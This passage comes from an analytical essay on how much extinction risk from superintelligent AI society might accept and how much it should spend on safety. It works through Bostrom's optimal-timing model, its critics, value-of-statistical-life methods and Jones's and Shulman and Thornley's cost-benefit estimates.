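None of this affects the calculation for people who already exist. If their remaining lives double, expected years of life alone justify a risk of up to 50%. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to much longer lives. His choice of subject surprised many readers because he is best known for arguing that the loss of future generations makes extinction uniquely bad.

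Bostrom assumes people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. At about 0.07% a year, that gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If δ is the chance that launching the AI kills everyone, the launch increases life expectancy when (1 − δ) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any δ below 97.1%. If each later year were also twice as good, the cutoff would be 98.6%. If AI added only 20 years of life without improving its quality, the cutoff would be 33.3%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

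These figures compare launching now with never launching. In a second model, society can wait while safety research lowers the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. If m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and s is the rate at which the risk falls, society maximises life expectancy by launching once the risk is down to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s).

If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, society should stop waiting once the risk falls to 18.6%. Waiting longer would lose more years of life to ordinary deaths than it saved. If the initial risk is 20%, society should wait about eight months.

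Bostrom then adds a 3% discount rate, a doubling of quality of life, and diminishing value for extra years. The table shows the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when a tenth of the risk disappears each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Model | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
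| With 3% discounting | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With diminishing value of extra years | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Even in the last row, society launches at a risk of about 18 to 21% unless the initial risk is lower. If half the risk disappears each year, society waits until the risk falls to about 4%. The speed of safety research therefore matters more than the initial risk. Bostrom expects this research to go fastest just after a capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He suggests developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months, or perhaps a few years, before full deployment.

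A prioritarian version of the model shortens the delay. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a catastrophe, and those close to death cannot wait for a safer system. The delay could instead lengthen if a life were complete at about seventy, because the young would then have the most to lose and the old little to gain. Bostrom rejects that idea, partly because old people value staying alive. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

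### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom publish a case for moving fast and then disown the recommendation. He also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

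The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, replying to the version on the forum LessWrong, objected that ordinary people want more than additional healthy years. They also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and the calculation leaves these wishes out. Bostrom answered that concern for relatives can favor either waiting or hurrying, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. He said that the wish for humanity to continue belonged in a separate analysis, which he had set aside. He wrote of the person-affecting stance, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance", but he thinks it may deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each moral theory has seats according to its plausibility.

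Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, argued that the assumptions determine the answer in advance. He said that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for any slim chance of living for centuries, and we would probably not be here. Bostrom replied that philosophers normally work out what a theory implies, and that he had done the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers.

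Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can be read as the expected share of people who die. His simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people. Harsanyi's sum does the same when it covers only living people. Counting future generations makes the 97% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 97%, because the surviving 3% could have descendants. Bostrom responded that the model shows only what happens to life expectancy, and that killing a random 97% of people would also produce very unequal outcomes.

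Even a modest concern for later generations can make the delays much longer. A commenter who rebuilt the model asked how long people would wait if they gave up a tenth of their maximum life expectancy for the sake of the future. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the delay rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's basic table would then be at least four years.

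The calculation also leaves out people born during the wait. A child born three years into a ten-year pause would be alive at the launch and could die if it went wrong. Most person-affecting views would count that death, since the child would exist by then. People born even later would lose almost nothing from a pause, because they would miss none of the benefits. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective if they make extinction less likely.

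### Do possible people have a claim?

One democratic defence of counting only the living is that governments get their authority from existing people, who can vote and who bear the burdens of public decisions. Bostrom argues in his replies that actual governments come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to weighing all possible people equally, and that they often leave debts for later generations to pay. But that doesn't show that governments should act this way. Democratic authority also concerns who makes decisions, not whose welfare the decision-makers should consider, and voters can take account of people who can't vote, such as young children.

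A deeper defence is that extinction wrongs nobody by preventing their existence, because they never exist to be wronged. Habryka answers by imagining that everyone alive becomes infertile but otherwise lives out a happy life. He expects almost any politician to regard this as a catastrophe. Suppose an AI raised every living person's utility from 0.65 to 0.66 but left them all infertile, and none of them wanted children. A sum that covers only existing people would rise, so the change would count as an improvement. Someone who thinks the change would be terrible already gives some value to lives that have not begun. The defence also makes it hard to explain why it would be wrong to create people whose lives are full of suffering, since they too would otherwise never exist.

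Karnofsky argues from Harsanyi's theorem itself that possible people have moral claims. He wants an ethics based on other people's needs instead of his own preferences, and he thinks the theorem's premises describe one well. Once society adds up utilities, a benefit to a million similar people is a million times as valuable as the same benefit to one, so a large enough group, which Karnofsky calls a "utility legion", can outweigh everything else. If never living would be a loss for a possible person, the people of the future form the largest legion. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be more than 10³⁸ of them.

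Giving future people less weight hardly helps. If each of the 10³⁸ counts for only a trillionth of a living person, together they still count for 10²⁶ people, compared with about eight billion alive today. But adding more future people moves the total view's cutoff toward the cutoff for future people alone, not toward zero. In the example with ten future people for each living one, multiplying the number of future people by a hundred lowers the total view's cutoff from 11% to 9.1%, almost exactly that level. The living then have practically no influence on the result. One of Bostrom's defenders on the forum finds this "ghastly", because it turns billions of real people into a rounding error.

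The weak point in Karnofsky's argument is the claim that never living would be a loss for the person concerned. Mogensen found it incredible that people who don't exist could have any level of welfare, and without a comparison between existing and not existing, ex ante Pareto gives society no reason to bring anyone into existence. A critical-level rule avoids this problem by treating an outcome with more good lives as better without claiming that it is better *for* the people who would otherwise not exist. But then the value of future lives comes from a judgment about the critical level c that society adds to the theorem.

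Karnofsky is cautious about his own conclusion. He says an ethics centred on others has some of its biggest problems in choosing whom to count, and that the mathematics probably fails if the list of people is infinite. He uses the argument mainly for voluntary decisions, such as where to donate money, and has a lot of sympathy for the view that good government policy involves more than utilitarianism. His argument therefore gives a philanthropist a stronger reason to work on preventing extinction than it gives a government to base its limit on risk on the interests of 10³⁸ possible people.

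### Is the concern of living people enough?

Society could avoid choosing a critical level by relying on what living people want for the future. Habryka thinks concern for the future is widespread, and points to climate policy and nuclear waste storage, which governments plan many decades ahead. His opponents reply that global birth rates are falling, that carbon emissions keep rising, and that most political debates are about living people. They also cite a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which most participants did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that humanity could survive. More participants did when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences, so the unprompted answers may reflect what people had in mind more than what they value.

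Even a strong wish for humanity to continue may be too weak to replace the interests of future people. If humanity's continuation is worth 0.5 to every living person, the cutoff falls from 35% to 23%, the same as when each person cared about one other person's survival. To lower it to the total view's 11%, continuation would have to be worth 2.1 to each person, more than twice as much as their own life in the good outcome. The wish would also be hardly any stronger if the future held a thousand times as many lives, because people's concern barely grows with the number of people it covers.

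If people stopped caring what happened after their deaths, the cutoff based on their wishes would rise from 23% back to 35%, while a society that counted future lives directly would keep its cutoff at 11%. That society might then refuse a 20% risk that every living person wanted to take. It could still satisfy the Pareto principle if future people were on the list and the gamble would make them worse off, but that again requires treating non-existence as worse for them than life.

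## Can the value of a statistical life put a price on extinction?

Governments put a price on risks to life whenever they decide whether a safer road or cleaner air is worth its cost. US agencies do this with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists infer from wages in dangerous jobs, purchases such as bike helmets, and surveys. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million.

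The figure follows from expected utility. Let u(w) be the utility of a living person with wealth w, let p be their risk of death, and count death as 0, so that their expected utility is (1 − p)u(w). Lowering the risk by a small amount Δ adds Δ × u(w). Paying a small sum m takes away m × (1 − p)u′(w), where u′(w) is the utility of one more dollar. At the most the person would pay, the two are equal, so

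VSL = m/Δ = u(w) / [(1 − p)u′(w)].

For everyday risks, p is close to 0, so the VSL is close to u(w)/u′(w). *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) gives a version that also counts what people leave to their heirs.

Adding up VSLs gives Harsanyi's sum with a particular set of weights. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) note in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* that it multiplies each person's utility by 1/u′(w), the inverse of their marginal utility of wealth. This gives the rich more weight, as measuring utility in units of present consumption did. In practice agencies use one average VSL for everybody. A proposal to use a higher figure for airline passengers failed, even though the passengers would have paid for the extra safety themselves. But agencies still count a dollar of cost or benefit the same whoever pays or receives it.

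### The rule for AI

Suppose a safe AI would be worth $500,000 to each person, and the value of a statistical life is $10 million. An extinction risk of δ costs each person δ × $10 million, so the gain justifies a risk of up to 0.5/10 = 5%. If people get the gain only when the AI turns out to be safe, the maximum falls to 0.5/10.5 = 4.8%. This equals the social cutoff when a present life is worth $10 million and the good outcome is worth $10.5 million.

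The $500,000 has to be the gain's value to people in today's money, which may be far less than the extra income. In Jones's earlier model with γ = 2, raising growth from 2% to 10% a year eventually makes people many times richer, but they value it at only 16.7 years of their present consumption, or about $670,000 for someone who consumes $40,000 a year.

### How much Jones would spend on safety

In 2025 Jones asked how much a society should pay to reduce the risk, assuming that someone will develop the AI anyway. He began by comparing the risk with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity while it tried to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In a survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones didn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier study,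 he and two co-authors assumed a mortality rate of 0.44% and found that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

The VSL leads to a large figure more directly. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is 5 to 6% of income each year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending may not be able to remove all of it.

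Jones's model therefore adds an assumption about what money can buy. Society spends a share s of its income on safety for T years and then faces a single risk of extinction,

δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(Ts).

Here δ₀ is the risk if society spends nothing, φ (phi) is the share of it that money can remove, and ξ (xi) is the fraction of that share that a whole year's GDP would remove. In the baseline δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both 50%, T is ten years and γ is 2. Spending a year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones's results, as a percentage of GDP spent every year, are:

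| Assumption | Best spending |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Twenty years to prepare | 10.2% |
| One future generation counted | 29.5% |

The last row adds one future person for each person alive and values each future life at twice an average American's remaining life. The other rows count only living people.

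Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the risk varied from 0 to 2%, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, and the effectiveness of spending from nothing to almost complete. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. With risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. The abstract of the published chapter (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*) keeps the paper's headline figures but changes the period of danger from the next decade to the next "decade or two". Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school in January 2026, still reported an average slightly above 8% and zero in about a third of cases.

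### Why 15.8% is too high

The baseline result contradicts the VSL it starts from. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. At that VSL, removing the entire 1% risk is worth only $100,000 a person, and this programme removes a third of the risk.

The likely cause is that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of sacrifice as one. If we count all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. With the same correction, the best amount would be zero in more than a third of the simulations.

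Large spending can still be justified if the risk is higher. In the corrected model, with Jones's other assumptions unchanged, some spending is worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the survey medians, the optimal amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Spending can also be worthwhile at lower risks if some measures are much more effective than Jones assumes.

### A cheaper programme

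Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that such measures exist. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the danger over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. These estimates imply that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

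Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme of vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, costing less than $400 billion. They expect it to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At a low VSL of $7 million, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. Their best guess is that the programme would lower the risk by 0.5 points. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

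The 0.1-point figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, and it makes this programme about thirty times as effective per dollar as Jones's baseline. Most of the money would also go to preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion, and on the strictest of these assumptions, that spending would be justified if it had only about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That is much easier to defend than a claim about what a whole year's GDP could achieve.

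The economist Joshua Gans is less hopeful. After the conference where Jones presented his paper, Gans wrote that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI was to slow its development dramatically, and that this wouldn't happen because the economic value of such AI was too high. If he is right, the main downside of making AI safer is the delay in its benefits, which neither calculation includes.

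Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of their calculation. They think a government that treated the loss of those generations as overwhelmingly important would have to accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk, perhaps cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground refuges. They also expect that it would lose its voters' support. Their proposed programme passes a cost-benefit test even when future generations are not counted. About 80% of the life-years it saves belong to Americans already alive, and those life-years are worth $517 billion. Governments could then add whatever people are willing to pay out of concern for the distant future.

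### What the United States pays to stop asteroids

The VSL comes from choices about road accidents and dangerous jobs, and people might value protection from extinction differently. In *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones, Chevalier (2025) looks at what the US government has spent on asteroid defence. She counts a generous $3 billion since 2015, including a mission that changed an asteroid's path in 2022. She guesses that this work halved an annual risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would wipe out the American population. Over ten years that saves about 4,100 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million, which is the $10 million VSL discounted for the ten years before the danger arrives.

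The estimate could be too low or too high. About two-fifths of the annual risk comes from "city-killer" asteroids that strike the United States, and these would not kill all 340 million Americans. Excluding them raises the estimate to about $1.2 million. But if the protection lasts longer than ten years, the same money saves more lives and the estimate falls.

A bigger difficulty is that the price of something can be far below what it is worth to the buyer. A family that buys a $20 smoke alarm might have been willing to pay $500 for it. Low spending shows that the government undervalues these lives only if it could have bought much more safety at a similar price and chose not to. Chevalier's assumption of constant returns to scale implies that it could have, but she acknowledges that returns may diminish, which would raise the implied value.

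Chevalier suggests several reasons for the low spending. One is that people may really consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths it involves. The opinion poll she cites gives this little support. Only 9% of American adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence, and 60% thought it should be the agency's highest priority, although they gave up nothing by saying so. Another is that people may find it hard to judge very small probabilities and so put little pressure on politicians. This fits the history better, because in 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90% of the larger asteroids near Earth and then left the project largely unfunded for years. Voters will probably find the risk from AI even harder to judge, because experts disagree about its probability.

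Her remaining explanation is that countries free-ride on one another's efforts. This may be why most of them spend almost nothing on asteroids, but it explains the $0.75 million less well, because that figure already excludes lives saved abroad. Free-riding is more dangerous with AI, because a country that speeds up its own AI development can undo the safety that others have paid for, while ignoring asteroids doesn't make them more likely to hit. Jones told Gilson that the laboratories face the same problem, since each expects the others to race whatever it does.

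Even if $0.75 million were the right value, removing a 1% risk would be worth $7,500 to each American, or about $2.6 trillion altogether. Shulman and Thornley's programme would fail at this value if it lowered the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. At their best guess of 0.5 points and a 3% discount rate, it would still pass, with benefits of about $500 billion.

### Large risks and limited wealth

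The VSL is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, so multiplying it by a large risk can be badly misleading. Take someone with $1 million whose utility is 1 − 1/(11w), where w is their wealth in millions. Their VSL is $10 million, and their utility stays below 1 however rich they become. The table compares the VSL calculation with what this person would pay or accept.

| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
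|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $999 | $1,001 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $91,000 | $112,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $333,000 | $1.1 million |
| 9% | $900,000 | $474,000 | $90 million |
| 10% | $1 million | $500,000 | no sum is enough |

Wealth limits what people can pay to avoid a risk, but not the compensation they can demand for accepting it. Martin and Pindyck cite an estimate that Americans with a VSL of $8.4 million would pay only $447,000 to escape certain death. Similarly, at a VSL of $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans add up to $3,400 trillion, or about 110 years of GDP, which is more than any country could pay.

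Defenders of the VSL can reply that they use it only for small changes in probability, and at 1% the three dollar columns are still fairly close. But the columns are no longer close at the level of risk that the rule for AI allows. The rule permits a 5% risk in return for $500,000, but the person in the table would accept only a 3.2% risk for that amount.

Choosing between the last two columns also means deciding whether developers have a right to deploy or the public has a right to safety. In the first case, the public has to pay developers to stop, and its offer is limited by its wealth. In the second, developers have to buy the public's consent, and at a 10% risk no amount of money would be enough for some people. Harsanyi's sum compares the utilities of deploying and holding back, so for this person it gives 3.2% whoever holds the right.

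Martin and Pindyck use the VSL to find the loss of consumption that would be as bad as dying, rather than multiplying it by large numbers of deaths. With a VSL of seven times a person's wealth and γ = 2, death is as bad as losing seven-eighths of one's consumption, and a disaster that kills 5% of the population is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. They find that society should be willing to give up more than 10% of its consumption permanently to prevent major pandemics.

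They justify their use of the VSL by noting that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. A high risk of extinction doesn't meet this condition. If we applied their formula to extinction anyway, the death of every American would be as bad as all of them living on about $5,000 a year. Billions of people live on less than that and want to go on living.

Their model also shows that an agency should not price each danger separately and add up the results. Suppose society would give up 10% of its consumption to prevent economic disasters, and 20% to prevent pandemics. It would give up less than 28% to prevent both. But the threat of one disaster makes preventing the other more valuable, so pricing AI risk on its own can also give too low a figure.

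### The victim who cannot be compensated

Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, considered the attempt to value life in money "more or less doomed to failure". If a government project were certain to kill one person in a large population, and everyone knew who it was, that person would refuse any finite sum, and no gain to the others could cover the compensation. If nobody knew, each person would see only a tiny risk and accept a small payment. But the government knows in both cases that someone will die, and Broome thought that ignorance of the victim's name should not turn an infinite cost into a modest one.

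The lecture *How to value a person’s life* describes a related conflict between cost–benefit analysis and expected utility theory. Suppose one policy gives each of a thousand people a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, and another kills one person for certain. If all of them are like the person in the table, cost–benefit analysis requires about $10 million in compensation for the first policy and an infinite amount for the second. Under Harsanyi's sum, the two policies are equally bad if everyone's life is worth the same.

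Jones-Lee replied to Broome a year later in *Trying to value a life* (1979). Defenders of the VSL usually argue that we should judge a policy by the risks people face when the government adopts it. Almost every large project kills somebody, and a government that treated each of these deaths as infinitely costly could not build roads or hospitals.

Broome's objection is weaker for extinction than for roads, because a catastrophe that kills everyone has no unidentified victims. But the compensation test itself still has a problem. If the risk is 10% and even one person is like the one in the table, the total compensation is infinite and that person has a veto, which nobody has under Harsanyi's sum.

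### Replacing the sum of VSLs

Adler and colleagues compare the VSL with several social welfare functions, which are rules for ranking policies by people's utilities instead of their willingness to pay. If the person in the table has a VSL of $10 million, a second person with the same utility function and half the wealth has a VSL of $2.25 million. Valued by VSL, reducing the richer person's risk therefore counts 4.4 times as much as reducing the poorer person's by the same amount. In Harsanyi's sum with equal weights, it counts 1.1 times as much. If society instead adds up the logarithms of people's expected utilities, which gives priority to those who are worse off, the two reductions count almost exactly the same.

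When a risk threatens both people equally, the choice of rule affects who should pay to reduce it. Suppose a safety programme costs $2,000 and cuts a shared risk by 1 in 5,000. It is worth $2,000 to the richer person and $450 to the poorer one. The total of $2,450 exceeds the cost, so the programme passes under the sum of VSLs even if each person pays half. With that split, it fails under Harsanyi's equally weighted sum of utilities, because losing $1,000 hurts the poorer person four times as much as the richer one. It passes under Harsanyi's sum if the richer person pays the full $2,000.

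The VSL also rises with the danger a person already faces. Someone who already has a 20% chance of dying has a VSL of $12.5 million instead of $10 million, because money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. Cost–benefit analysis would therefore put a higher price on each percentage point of safety if AI were already very dangerous, whereas in Harsanyi's sum a point of survival is worth the same at any level of risk. Some of the other rules also give extra weight to deaths that occur together, which neither Harsanyi's sum nor the sum of VSLs does.

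Adler and colleagues don't choose a single rule, but all the rules they consider require a common scale for people's utilities. Cost–benefit analysts have often tried to do without one by using the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome criticizes the US Environmental Protection Agency for relying on this criterion in 2023 to value lives by willingness to pay without adjusting for wealth. He argues that the criterion was discredited seventy years ago and that comparisons between people cannot be avoided.
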